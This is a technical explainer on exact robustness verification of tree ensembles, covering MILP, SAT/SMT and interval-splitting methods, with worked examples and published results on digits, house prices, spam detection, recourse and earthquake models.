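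& p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4 \in \{0, 1\}, \quad \text{all leaf variables in } [0, 1].
\end{aligned}
$$

Tree B splits at 4 first here. Splitting at 5 first would change its two lines but not the answer. For $L_\infty$, the first line becomes "minimize $b$", and the program gains the constraints $3 - p_1 - 2p_2 \le b$ and $2.5 - 1.5p_3 - p_4 \le b$.

The two distances lead to different answers:

| | $L_0$ | $L_\infty$ |
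|---|---|---|
| $p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4$ | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Leaf variables equal to 1 | $a_2, b_1, c_2$ | $a_3, b_3, c_1$ |
| Score | 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 | −1 + 4 − 2 = 1 |
| Minimum | 1 feature | 2.5 |
| An input in that cell | (5.0001, 2.5) | (3.0001, 5.0001) |

Both minima match the results of measuring every cell.

### Branch and bound

Solvers find the minimum with a method called branch and bound. They start by dropping the requirement that the split variables be whole numbers. This leaves an ordinary linear program, called the linear relaxation, which is much easier to solve. Every solution to the original program also satisfies the relaxation, so the relaxation's minimum is a lower bound on the true distance.

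In the $L_\infty$ example, the relaxation has a minimum of about 1.52, with $p_2 \approx 0.74$ and $p_3 = p_4 \approx 0.39$. No input corresponds to these fractions, so the solver picks one of the fractional variables, say $p_2$, and splits the problem in two:

| Problem | Minimum of the relaxation | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| original | 1.52 | $p_2$ is fractional, so branch on it |
| $p_2 = 1$, i.e. $x'_1 \le 5$ | 2.5 | all split variables are whole: an adversarial input at distance 2.5 |
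| $p_2 = 0$, i.e. $x'_1 > 5$ | 3 | nothing here can beat 2.5, so discard it |

The solver finds the answer by solving three linear programs, without checking the cells with $x'_1 > 5$ individually. On a larger model, most subproblems still have fractional solutions, so the solver keeps splitting them until it has solved or discarded every subproblem.

During the search, the value of the best solution so far is an upper bound on $r^*$, and the smallest relaxation value among the open subproblems is a lower bound. A solver that runs out of time can therefore still report both bounds.

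The running time depends heavily on the encoding. According to Parmentier and Vidal, a good encoding has few binary variables, little symmetry and a relaxation whose minimum is close to the true one. Encodings often express an "if this, then that" condition as a linear constraint with a very large constant that switches the constraint off when the condition fails, but such constants tend to weaken the relaxation. Kantchelian and colleagues avoid them and report that their relaxations are tight in practice, though the gap between the relaxed and true minimums can still be wide on large ensembles.

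### What it means when there is no solution

If some input $x'$ in the other class exists, we can satisfy every constraint by setting each split variable to 1 if its condition holds for $x'$ and 0 otherwise, and setting the variable of each leaf that $x'$ reaches to 1. So if the constraints have no solution, no such $x'$ exists. Conversely, every solution corresponds to such an input, because it describes a combination of leaves whose boxes share at least one point. The encoding is therefore sound and complete, apart from rounding.

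Without further constraints, "no solution" means that the ensemble gives every possible input the same class, which is rare for a trained model. The result is more useful when $x'$ has to stay within some domain. Within $L_\infty$ radius 2 of $(2, 2.5)$, for example, $x'_1$ is at most 4 and $x'_2$ at most 4.5, which fixes $p_2 = 1$ and $p_4 = 1$. The score then can't exceed −1 even if the other split variables take fractional values, so the solver finds the program infeasible before branching. Adding up the highest leaf that each tree can reach within this radius gave a bound of +2, which couldn't rule out an adversarial input. The program gives a tighter bound because $p_3$ links trees A and B.

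For other distances, one can constrain the objective to be at most $\varepsilon$ (or $\varepsilon^2$ for $L_2$). The solver then only has to find a solution or show that there is none. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* notes that this can be much easier than finding the minimum.

*Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) states that any solution is a genuine adversarial example, and that if no solution exists, the model is provably robust. Proving that no solution exists requires the solver to finish. If it reaches its time limit without finding one, the inputs it has not ruled out may still include an adversarial example.

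### How it performed on handwritten digits

Kantchelian and colleagues tested the program on 2s and 6s from MNIST, with 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images of 784 pixels each. Their boosted model had 1,000 trees of depth 4, which gives the program at most 15,000 split variables and 16,000 leaf variables. Their random forest had 80 trees up to 22 levels deep. They picked 100 test images that all the models in their comparison classified correctly, and used the commercial solver Gurobi to compute each image's nearest adversarial input under all four distances.

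Gurobi found the optimum for both tree ensembles, and these exact distances revealed how brittle the two models are.

Two of the three reviewers of the paper by Kantchelian and colleagues were uneasy that the evidence came from one image dataset. One of them suspected that boosted trees are brittle on images because they rely on a few pixels, and asked what would happen on data with few features. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) later used the same program to measure the average $L_\infty$ distance to the nearest adversarial input for normally trained GBDTs on four datasets, with features scaled from 0 to 1. The average was 0.061 on the same two digits. It was 0.034 on cod-rna, a genetics dataset with eight features, so having few features doesn't prevent brittleness. But it was 0.219 on breast-cancer, which has ten features.

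The time needed to find an exact answer varies widely. Chen, Wang and colleagues say the program takes up to an hour per adversarial example, depending on the size of the model, and conclude that it is too slow to generate training data.

### A model the solver could not finish

Kantchelian and colleagues also tried to make their boosted model harder to evade, using a method they call adversarial boosting. Before training each new tree, they altered every training image to push the current model as far as possible towards the wrong class. They changed at most 28 pixels per image, by any amount. This limit is the length of the image's diagonal in pixels, and is too small to turn a 2 into a 6. They then trained the new tree on the original and altered images together, all with their correct labels.

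This requires more than 11 million altered images over 1,000 rounds, so they used a fast greedy method instead of the MILP to generate them. The method repeatedly changes whichever single pixel moves the score most. To find that pixel, it walks down each tree and abandons a branch as soon as reaching it would require changing two pixels. This search takes $O(|f| \log |f|)$ time for a model of size $|f|$, whereas trying every one-pixel change on the whole ensemble takes time roughly proportional to $|f|$ times the number of trees.

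The hardened model needed trees of depth 6 instead of 4 to reach an acceptable error rate. At that depth it misclassified 0.20% of the test images, compared with 0.25% for the original model. But Gurobi could no longer finish its search, and after a day on a six-core machine, branch and bound was still opening new subproblems. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore gave the solver the greedy method's answer as a starting point and reported the best solution it had after an hour.

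By this measure, the hardened model had the highest $L_0$ distances of the models compared, but its $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances were significantly lower than those of the original boosted model. A plausible reason is that each altered image contained a few large changes, so training on these images did nothing to discourage sensitivity to small changes in many pixels.

The losses under $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ are more certain than the gain under $L_0$. The distances reported for the original model are exact, but those for the hardened model are upper bounds. Under $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, these upper bounds are below the original model's exact distances, so the hardened model is easier to evade. The gain under $L_0$ might be smaller than it looks, because an hour of search may have missed closer inputs. The solver's lower bounds would have shown how much of the gain was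 certain, but the paper doesn't report them.

A reviewer asked Kantchelian and colleagues whether combining several distances in one objective would avoid the trade-off. The trade-off is at least not inevitable, since Chen, Wang and colleagues found that training models against changes of limited cost could also improve their robustness under $L_1$ and $L_2$.

### Impossible inputs and unequal costs

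The nearest adversarial input is of little interest if it could never occur. Suppose a model encodes an applicant's housing as three yes/no features: owner, tenant and other. Exactly one of them should be 1, but nothing in the program so far prevents an $x'$ that is both owner and tenant. This is known as a one-hot encoding, and one equation is enough to enforce it. If $p_i = 1$ means that feature $i$ is 0, then $K$ such features need

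$$p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_K = K - 1.$$

Other restrictions are just as simple. Fixing all of a feature's split variables at their current values keeps the feature unchanged. Fixing only those that are already 0 for $x$ lets the feature increase but not decrease.

The objective is flexible too. Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that the usual distances suit security applications badly because they charge the same price for every feature and for both directions of change. Someone trying to get past a spam filter can buy new domain names more cheaply than they can rent new servers. It is easier to remove a signature from a piece of malware than to add one from Microsoft. They therefore minimize

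$$\sum_{j:\, x'_j > x_j} w_j \,(x'_j - x_j) \;+\; \sum_{j:\, x'_j < x_j} w'_j \,(x_j - x'_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the cost of raising feature $j$ by one unit and $w'_j$ the cost of lowering it. In the program, this only means multiplying each gap by the right price before computing the weights, so it adds no variables or constraints.

Weighting the features differently can change which input is nearest. In the example, the nearest input under $L_1$ moves $x_1$ past 5, a distance of 3. If changes to $x_2$ have weight $w$ and changes to $x_1$ have weight 1, the weighted distance to the top middle cell is $1 + 2.5w$, so that cell is nearer when $w < 0.8$.

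Chen, Wang and colleagues applied this to a detector of spam links on Twitter. They sorted the cost of raising and of lowering each feature into four levels, from negligible to high. For instance, lengthening a chain of redirects has a negligible cost, and shortening it has a low cost. They then trained models using these costs, and evading the best of them cost 10.6 times as much as evading a normally trained model. The figure depends on their judgement, because the weights reflect a relative ranking of costs rather than measured prices.

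### The cheapest change that reverses a decision

When a bank's model rejects a loan application, the nearest input of the other class shows what the applicant would have to change. Parmentier and Vidal give the example of someone who needs an annual income of \$40,000 instead of \$30,000. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, or recourse if the person can act on it. The mathematical problem is the same as before, but a small distance now helps the applicant instead of an attacker.

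Exact answers matter because an approximate method may suggest a much larger change than a person needs to make. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, cite earlier comparisons in which approximate methods found changes more than 10 times as large as the smallest possible one.

Parmentier and Vidal designed an encoding with far fewer binary variables. An input passes through at most one node at each depth of a tree, so one binary variable per depth is enough to record whether the input goes left or right. For 100 trees of depth 8, this takes 800 binary variables for the branches, compared with up to 25,500 if each split had its own. The remaining variables for branches and numerical features can be continuous. Parmentier and Vidal report finding optimal explanations within seconds for ensembles of hundreds of trees on datasets with over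 fifty features, orders of magnitude faster than two earlier MILPs for explanations.

The most recent timings come from *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026), a method for training GBDTs so that more rejected people can reverse the decision with a small enough change. It caps the total change, measured by how far each feature moves in the ranking of the population, and checks whether any change within the cap leads to approval. On models with 100 trees of depth 8, solving an exact program took between 0.9 and 4.1 seconds per person, using the open-source solver SCIP on either a laptop-class processor or four virtual cores in the cloud. With a limit of 20 seconds per person, SCIP settled all but one of 35,009 cases. The paper counts the remaining person as having no recourse by convention, without a proof.

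A fast check can also look for a valid change without a solver, in about a millisecond. It goes through the trees one by one. In each tree, it picks the side of the root split that guarantees the highest leaf value within the budget, and from then on it stays inside that region. If the guaranteed values add up to more than 0, it has found a valid change.

The check can miss changes that exist. Take the example with an $L_1$ budget of 3.1:

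| Tree | Side chosen | Guaranteed value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1 > 3$ | −1 | the other side gives −3 |
| B | $x_2 > 4$ | +2 | the other side gives −1 |
| C | $x_1 \le 5$ | −2 | the budget no longer reaches $x_1 > 5$ |

The total is −1, so the check finds nothing. But moving $x_1$ alone to 5.001, a distance of 3.001, gives a score of +2. The exact program finds this input because it can change its choice for tree B.

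The exact results show how much the faster methods miss on real data. Among the people whose cases SCIP decided on CERBO's models, 79% had recourse. A heuristic search found it for 77%, and the fast check proved it for 57%. The heuristic is nearly as good as the exact program on these models, but Hossain and colleagues had to run the exact program to establish this. The exact program's times are for yes/no questions at a fixed budget on models of moderate size. They are little guide to cases such as the 300-tree HIGGS model, for which an exact solver needed over an hour per input.

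MILP is also no longer the obvious choice among exact methods. Khouna and colleagues compared it with several alternatives on ten datasets and three types of ensemble, and constraint programming performed best overall. Constraint programming represents each numerical feature by the number of the interval it lies in, so $x_1$ in the example would need one variable with the values 0, 1 and 2 instead of $p_1$ and $p_2$. A solver called CP-SAT then removes values that contradict the constraints. MILP, with Parmentier and Vidal's encoding and Gurobi, stayed competitive for ensembles that add up scores rather than count votes, provided that each feature had a moderate number of thresholds. It did best when only solving time counted, which is a fair measure when there are many inputs to check, because most of the mixed-integer program depends only on the ensemble and can be built once.

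## How do SAT and SMT solvers prove that no adversarial input exists?

A SAT solver decides whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic, such as $x_1 \le 3$ or $a + b + c > 0$. To verify a tree ensemble, one writes a formula that only adversarial inputs within a given radius can satisfy, and uses the solver to check whether any exist. This answers the fixed-radius question directly, but finding the smallest distance $r^*$ takes a binary search over the radius, whereas a MILP can search for it directly.

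### From trees to a formula

Each tree gets a variable for its output, here $a$, $b$ and $c$ for trees A, B and C. Sato, Kuruma and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges*, write one implication for each path from the root to a leaf. For tree A this gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
&(x_1 \le 3 \;\rightarrow\; a = -3) \\
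\wedge\; &(x_1 > 3 \wedge x_2 \le 4 \;\rightarrow\; a = 2) \\
\wedge\; &(x_1 > 3 \wedge x_2 > 4 \;\rightarrow\; a = -1).
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and". An implication whose left side is false counts as true. Every input makes exactly one of the three left sides true, so only that implication constrains $a$, setting it to the value of the leaf that the input reaches.

There are other ways to write the same tree. Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, join the paths with "or", so that one path's conditions and leaf value must hold together. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, nests the splits inside each other:

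$$a = \text{if } x_1 \le 3 \text{ then } -3 \text{ else (if } x_2 \le 4 \text{ then } 2 \text{ else } -1).$$

The nested form is shorter because each split appears only once. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,024 paths with ten conditions each, or 10,240 conditions in total, but only 1,023 splits.

The ensemble score is one more equation, $s = a + b + c$. What remains is the robustness claim, which for the input $(2, 2.5)$ and $L_\infty$ radius 2 says that *every* input in the region has $s \le 0$. A solver looks for a single set of values, so one gives it the opposite claim, that *some* input in the region has a positive score:

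$$0 \le x_1 \le 4, \quad 0.5 \le x_2 \le 4.5, \quad s > 0.$$

SMT solvers handle strict inequalities exactly, so the formula doesn't need the small margin that a MILP needs. In the example, the formula is unsatisfiable at radius 2.5 and satisfiable at any larger radius.

### What the two answers mean

When the solver answers "satisfiable", it also gives a value for every variable. At radius 2.75, for example, it might return the adversarial input $x = (3.5, 5.1)$, with $a = -1$, $b = 4$, $c = -2$ and $s = 1$.

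"Unsatisfiable" means that no values make the formula true. As with the MILP, any adversarial input in the region would give a solution, so the region contains no adversarial input.

The solver treats each comparison as a yes/no variable and tries combinations of values, while an arithmetic component checks whether the chosen comparisons can hold together. When they can't, the solver records the conflict and never tries that combination again. At radius 2, $x_1$ is at most 4, so $c$ must be −2 and $a + b$ must exceed 2. Since $x_2$ is at most 4.5, $b$ is at most 2, so $a$ must be 2, and then $b$ must be 2 as well. But $a = 2$ requires $x_2 \le 4$ and $b = 2$ requires $x_2 > 4$, so no adversarial input exists within this radius.

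An "unsatisfiable" result is harder to check than a "satisfiable" one, because it applies to the model only if the formula represents the model correctly. Kumar points out two easy mistakes with XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees. XGBoost stores the constant base value separately from the trees, and leaving it out shifts every score. It also computes with 32-bit numbers, while the solver computes exactly, so Kumar rounds all thresholds and inputs to 32 bits. Kumar also ran every counterexample through the real model, and the scores agreed. An "unsatisfiable" result provides no input to test this way, so rounding in the model's sum could still make the proof wrong for the real model.

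### Removing leaves that are too far away

Einziger and colleagues built a tool called VeriGB around Z3, a widely used SMT solver. Before it calls Z3, VeriGB removes every path that would require some feature to move by more than $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 2$, this deletes two leaves from the example:

| Leaf | Change needed from $(2, 2.5)$ | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| A, −3 | none | yes |
| A, +2 | $x_1$ by 1 | yes |
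| A, −1 | $x_1$ by 1, $x_2$ by 1.5 | yes |
| B, −1 | none | yes |
| B, +2 | $x_2$ by 1.5 | yes |
| B, +4 | $x_2$ by 2.5 | **no** |
| C, −2 | none | yes |
| C, +1 | $x_1$ by 3 | **no** |

Removing these leaves can't change the answer, because any input that reaches one lies outside the radius. For $L_1$, VeriGB adds up the changes that a path requires and deletes the path if the total exceeds $\varepsilon$.

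With more than two classes, VeriGB compares the current class with each other class in a separate check, as Chen and colleagues do. A handwritten digit needs nine checks, and a German traffic sign from a dataset with 43 classes needs 42. The checks run in parallel, and all of them stop once one finds an adversarial input. The model is robust at the original input only if every check returns "unsatisfiable".

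This is correct when the question is whether the prediction can change at all, but it can go wrong when the question is whether the prediction can change to a *particular* class. For example, if the current class scores 5, the target 6 and a third class 9, the target beats the current class but the model predicts the third. *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos et al., 2024) shows that naive reductions to two classes can give incorrect results.

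### How many inputs VeriGB settled

Einziger and colleagues gave VeriGB ten minutes per input on a virtual machine with 36 cores. For MNIST, they picked 20 training images of each digit at random. The table shows the results for $\varepsilon = 1$, where each pixel can change by one step on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Depth | Trees | Accuracy | Proved robust | Adversarial input found | Out of time |
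|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 87.9% | 16.5% | 83.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 100 | 94.4% | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 50 | 96.4% | 53.5% | 40.5% | 6% |
| 8 | 100 | 97% | 29% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 50 | 96.7% | 53% | 38.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 97.3% | 15% | 25% | 60% |

VeriGB settled only 40% of the images for the most accurate model, so the robust share could be anywhere from 15% to 75%. Timeouts also distort comparisons between radii. For the model with 50 trees of depth 8, the share proved robust rises from 40% at $\varepsilon = 3$ to 42.5% at $\varepsilon = 5$. The true share cannot rise with the radius, but the proved share did because fewer searches ran out of time at $\varepsilon = 5$.

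The traffic sign models were much easier. Only about 1% of the searches ran out of time, even for large models, and VeriGB proved 78% to 88% of the images robust. For models that predict house prices, VeriGB checked whether changing six floor areas by up to 160 square feet each could move the predicted price by more than \$100,000. No search ran out of time on models with fewer than 500 trees, and 16% did with 500 trees.

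The counterexamples show that a confident prediction is not necessarily robust. One model classified an image as a 1 with 95% confidence. After changes of at most 3 per pixel, it classified the image as a 7 with 90% confidence.

Einziger and colleagues also compared digit models of nearly equal accuracy, again at $\varepsilon = 1$:

| Depth | Trees | Accuracy | Proved robust | Adversarial input found |
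|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 95.6% | 53% | 44% |
| 5 | 65 | 95.7% | 52% | 47% |
| 7 | 40 | 95.8% | 52% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 20 | 95.6% | 39.5% | 60.5% |
| 20 | 18 | 95.8% | 27.5% | 72.5% |

They conclude that shallower trees tend to be more robust. Timeouts can't explain the difference, since at most 3% of the searches ran out of time. But the deeper models also have fewer trees, and the number of trees affects robustness too. At depth 10, going from 20 trees to 50 cut the share of images with an adversarial input from 60.5% to 38.5%. Among the models with 20 trees, those of depth 8 and 10 were more robust than the one of depth 3, which was also much less accurate. The house price models are better evidence for the effect of depth, because they all fit the data about equally well and deeper trees were less robust even with the same number of trees.

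### Dividing a question that takes too long

A MILP solver that runs out of time can still give bounds on $r^*$, but an unfinished yes/no search gives none. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, get partial answers by dividing the input region. They first remove unreachable leaves, as VeriGB does, and run Z3 with a time limit. If Z3 times out, they cut the region in two at one of the ensemble's splits, choosing the one that makes the most leaves unreachable. They then treat each half as a new problem, and different machines can solve the halves in parallel. Proving robustness requires "unsatisfiable" for both halves, while an adversarial input in either half disproves it.

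In the example at radius 2, the best cut is at $x_2 = 4$. Below the cut, tree B can only give −1 and tree C only −2, so the score is at most 2 − 1 − 2 = −1. Above it, tree A can give at most −1, so the score is at most −1 + 2 − 2 = −1. Adding up each tree's highest remaining leaf therefore proves both halves safe, although it could not prove the whole region safe.

Removing unreachable leaves from a 50-tree model for MNIST eliminated about 80% of its roughly 5,000 leaves, and Z3 solved the remaining problem without cuts. Cuts mattered more for a model that predicts how many views a video will get from the words in its title and description. The test questions for that model fixed only eight words and left the others open. With cuts, none of the 50 questions timed out.

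Devos and colleagues also compared this method with the incomplete verifier by Chen and colleagues. For each of 250 images of digits, they tested whether changing every pixel by less than 10 out of 255 could make the model predict each of the nine other digits. Whenever this was impossible, their method proved it, while the incomplete verifier left 5.7% of the cases undecided. The gain from exact answers was therefore modest on this model.

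A bigger advantage of SMT is that it can handle unusual questions. Devos and colleagues also asked for changes of less than 75 per pixel and less than 3,000 in total that would make the model at least 99% confident in a wrong digit. Each of these 2,250 questions took between 10 and 45 seconds.

The solver can run out of time even on small models. In a fairness test on a 30-tree model, it quickly found examples of unequal treatment at low confidence levels and ruled them out at high ones, but it hit its 20-minute limit at intermediate levels.

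### From one counterexample to a range

A single counterexample shows that something is wrong, but not how many other inputs have the same problem. Sato and colleagues wanted to build a filter that catches all such inputs and sends them to separate software. Their method starts from one counterexample and grows a box around it. It extends the box along one feature at a time, by a hundredth of the feature's range in their experiments, and uses the solver to check whether the new strip contains another violation. If so, the strip joins the box. When no direction yields a new violation, the method excludes the box and searches for a counterexample elsewhere. Once the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the boxes contain every violating input.

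The boxes also contain harmless inputs, which the filter would catch too. To catch fewer of them, the method cuts the boxes along strips where the solver found no violation and discards the pieces that contain no violations.

Sato and colleagues tested three rules on a house price model with seven features and 100 trees of depth 3:

| Rule | Result | Solver calls | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price is below \$10 million | proved | 1 | 1.5 s |
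| The price is above \$50,000 | violated, two boxes | 1,097 | 12 min |
| A living area of at least 7,000 square feet means a price of at least \$500,000 | violated, one box | 822 | 18 min |

Cutting the box for the living area rule reduced its volume by about a quarter.

The method slows down sharply as the model grows. The search for houses priced at \$50,000 or less exceeded its 24-hour limit when the model had 190 or more trees. According to Urban and Miné, each additional level of depth multiplied the verification time by 10 to 100, and the approach is practical for fewer than 200 trees with a depth below 5.

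VeriGB could handle house price models with hundreds of trees of depth up to 10, probably because each check covered only a small region around one house. Checking a rule about all houses involves far more of the model. Kuruma, Myojin and colleagues at Hitachi later reported in *Formal Verification of AI Model Bahaviors Trained by XGBoost Machine-learning Method* (2022) that verification frequently fails to finish in a practical time. In *Formal Verification and Summarization of Results for Tree Ensemble Models* (2024), Matsunaga and Yoshimura also check models against general rules and then summarize the results.

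General-purpose solvers now face competition from tools built specifically for trees. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, which studies tree ensembles that choose a system's next action, reports that one such tool, Veritas, vastly outperformed the general-purpose solvers Z3 and Gurobi.

### Which limits a proof needs

Often only some of the constraints in an unsatisfiable formula are needed to make it unsatisfiable. A minimal unsatisfiable core is a set of constraints that can't all be satisfied together, but could be if any one of them were removed. In the example at radius 2, the core contains the three trees, the score condition and the upper limits $x_1 \le 4$ and $x_2 \le 4.5$. It doesn't contain the lower limits, so the prediction would stay the same however far either feature fell.

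*VARF* (2020), a tool that verifies random forests with SMT solvers, uses such cores to explain why a forest is robust at a given input. It also measures how much each feature contributes to that robustness.

### Doing without arithmetic

The solver can work without arithmetic on features. A tree ensemble's output depends only on which split conditions hold, so the split variables of the MILP encoding can replace $x_1$ and $x_2$, and logical clauses can replace that encoding's ordering constraints. If the trees vote, the solver only has to count votes, which plain SAT can express.

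MaxSAT can handle trees with weighted leaves. A MaxSAT solver must satisfy all "hard" clauses while maximizing the total weight of the "soft" clauses it satisfies. The hard clauses describe the trees and the radius, and each leaf becomes a soft clause with its value as the weight. Weights can't be negative, so we add 3 to every leaf in tree A, 1 in tree B and 2 in tree C. The score is then positive only if the total weight is above 6. At radius 2 the maximum is 5, so the region is safe.

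Kumar cites work by Ignatiev and colleagues that uses MaxSAT for the related task of finding a small set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take.

### Checking earthquake models against physical rules

Kumar applied SMT to models that predict lateral spreading, in which an earthquake liquefies the soil and the ground slides towards a free face, such as a riverbank. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. The main model has 100 trees of depth 5 with 2,380 leaves in total, and uses four features: groundwater depth, distance to the free face, slope, and peak ground acceleration, which measures the strength of the shaking. Kumar checked four rules across almost the whole range of the data:

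- **A:** If the groundwater is deeper than 5 m, the model predicts no spreading.
- **B:** Stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.
- **C:** More than 2.5 km from a free face and with shaking below 0.35 g, the model predicts no spreading.
- **D:** The same as C, but only for ground with a slope below 0.1%.

Kumar also tested models trained with monotone constraints, which let the prediction move in only one direction as a feature increases. Some of the models were Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs), which add up functions of one or two features each.

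| Model | Accuracy | Rules proved | Rules violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 82.5% | none | A, B, C, D |
| XGBoost, three features constrained | 69.3% | B | A, C, D |
| EBM | 80.1% | none | A, B, C, D |
| EBM, shaking constrained | 70.5% | B | A, C, D |
| EBM, all features constrained | 67.2% | B, C, D | A |

Some violations are more serious than others. The unconstrained XGBoost model broke rule C only in a strip about 5 m wide, just beyond the 2.5 km limit. Testing the model on a grid of 1.6 billion points took 184 seconds and missed the strip, while Z3 found a violation in 0.19 seconds. But the model would apparently have passed if the limit had been 2.51 km. Its violation of rule A is more serious. The model broke that rule at every limit Kumar tried between 3 and 6 m, and predicted spreading with 91% confidence at one possible site with groundwater at 5.65 m.

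Z3 found a violation of each rule in the unconstrained XGBoost model within a second. Proofs could take much longer. Rule B compares two inputs, so the formula has to contain the whole model twice, and proving the rule for the constrained XGBoost model took 480 seconds. Kumar found a much faster way, which is to check each tree separately. If no tree's output falls as the shaking increases, the sum can't fall either. Checking all 100 trees took 0.6 seconds in total. If one tree had failed its check, this would not have shown that the model breaks the rule, because the other trees' outputs might rise enough to offset the fall.

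## How does splitting the input region into boxes settle the question?

An alternative to using an SMT solver is to send a whole region of inputs through the trees at once and see which scores can come out. This idea comes from abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s. An analyser of this kind works without running the program. It replaces the exact value of each variable with a simpler description, often an interval, that covers every value the variable could take. Urban and Miné report that Astrée, an analyser for aviation software, handles programs of a few million lines this way with very few false alarms. Researchers have also applied the idea to neural networks.

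This kind of analysis is sound but incomplete for ordinary programs. For tree ensembles it can also be complete, because one can split the region until the intervals are exact.

### Adding up intervals

We return to the inputs within $L_\infty$ radius 2 of $(2, 2.5)$. For each tree, we find the smallest and largest values among the leaves whose boxes overlap this region.

| Tree | Reachable leaves | Smallest | Largest |
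|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3, +2, −1 | −3 | +2 |
| B | −1, +2 | −1 | +2 |
| C | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| **Sum** | | **−6** | **+2** |

Every input in the region scores between −6 and +2. If the upper bound were 0 or less, the region would be proven safe, and if the lower bound were above 0, every input in it would be adversarial. Since the range allows both classes, it doesn't show whether the region contains an adversarial input.

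Splitting the region at $x_2 = 4$, the same cut that helped the SMT solver, settles the question. The score lies between −6 and −1 in the lower half and between −3 and −1 in the upper half, so the whole region is safe. This proof takes two additions and doesn't need a solver.

### Why the splitting has to end

One systematic way to split the region is to cut it along the leaf boxes of one tree at a time. Inside each piece, that tree has a single value. If a piece is still undecided, it is cut again along the next tree's leaf boxes. After the last tree, each remaining piece lies inside one leaf of every tree, so its smallest and largest scores are equal and the answer is certain.

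At radius 2.75, where an adversarial input exists, the procedure runs as follows:

| Box within the region | Score range | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| whole region | −6 to +4 | undecided, split by tree A |
| $x_1 \le 3$ | −6 to −1 | safe |
| $x_1 > 3$, $x_2 \le 4$ | −1 | safe |
| $x_1 > 3$, $x_2 > 4$ | −1 to +1 | undecided, split by tree B |
| $x_1 > 3$, $4 < x_2 \le 5$ | −1 | safe |
| $x_1 > 3$, $x_2 > 5$ | +1 | adversarial |

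The last row is a whole box of adversarial inputs, whereas an SMT solver would return only one input. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* also relies on the fact that an ensemble cuts the input space into finitely many boxes, but uses it to measure how widespread violations of a property are.

The method is exact only because each split tests one feature. A split such as $x_1 \le 3$ divides a box into exactly two smaller boxes. If the split were $x_1 + x_2 \le 5$ instead, it would cut off a corner, and a box drawn around either part would include points from the other. Trees with such splits need shapes that can also limit sums and differences of features.

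The order in which trees are used to split the region affects the amount of work. At radius 2, splitting by tree B produces the two safe halves above, and splitting by tree A produces three safe boxes. Splitting by tree C doesn't divide the region, since the region reaches only one of its leaves.

The procedure always ends, but it may take far too long. With 25 full trees of depth 10, there are about $10^{75}$ ways to pick one leaf per tree. Most of these are never examined, either because their leaves conflict or because a box is decided early, but the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of trees.

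### VoTE: from listing every combination to splitting on demand

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani first built their tool VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles) to list the leaf combinations one by one. It follows a path down the first tree, carries the resulting box into the second tree, and so on. It abandons a path as soon as the box becomes empty. At each split it tries the smaller part of the box first, because this finds empty boxes sooner. On handwritten digits this made it up to 12 times faster than always going left first. VoTE also adds up the leaf values with the same numerical precision as the libraries that trained the models, so that its rounding errors match theirs.

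Listing combinations worked well with few features. In one case study, models predicted from six features whether two vehicles would collide. For the largest forest, with 25 trees of depth 20, VoTE checked 3,000 test inputs in 42 minutes, allowing each feature to change by 0.05 on normalized data. Adding noisy copies of the training inputs raised the share of robust inputs from 29.6% to 32.7%, but the check then took almost 15 hours. Forests trained on the original data had many branches shorter than the maximum depth, and so fewer combinations.

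VoTE did not scale to digit images with 784 pixels. It could list all leaf combinations of a model with four trees of depth 10, but with five trees Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani gave up after 72 hours. When there are many features, two trees rarely test the same one, so few leaf combinations conflict and VoTE can discard little. To get any robustness results on digits, they allowed changes only inside a window of 5 × 5 pixels, which they moved across the image.

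Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, then added the interval check before each split. A separate component checks the range of outputs and returns "pass", "fail" or "unsure", and VoTE splits only when the result is "unsure". The times below are for a whole test set.

| Task | Model | Listing all combinations | Splitting on demand |
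|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | forest, 25 trees of depth 15 | 1,637 s | 2 s |
| Digits, 5 × 5 windows | forest, 50 trees of depth 5 | 21,041 s | 91 s |
| Digits, 5 × 5 windows | GBDT, 75 trees of depth 10 | 689 s | 183 s |

VoTE could now also handle changes to every pixel at once. It took about two hours on a forest with 50 trees of depth 10 and produced no result for 75 trees of that depth. For the 50-tree forest, it proved 80.8% of the images robust when changes had to fit in a window, but only 31.4% when they could be anywhere in the image. The time per image also varied widely. In one of the slower experiments, a single image took 34% of the total time.

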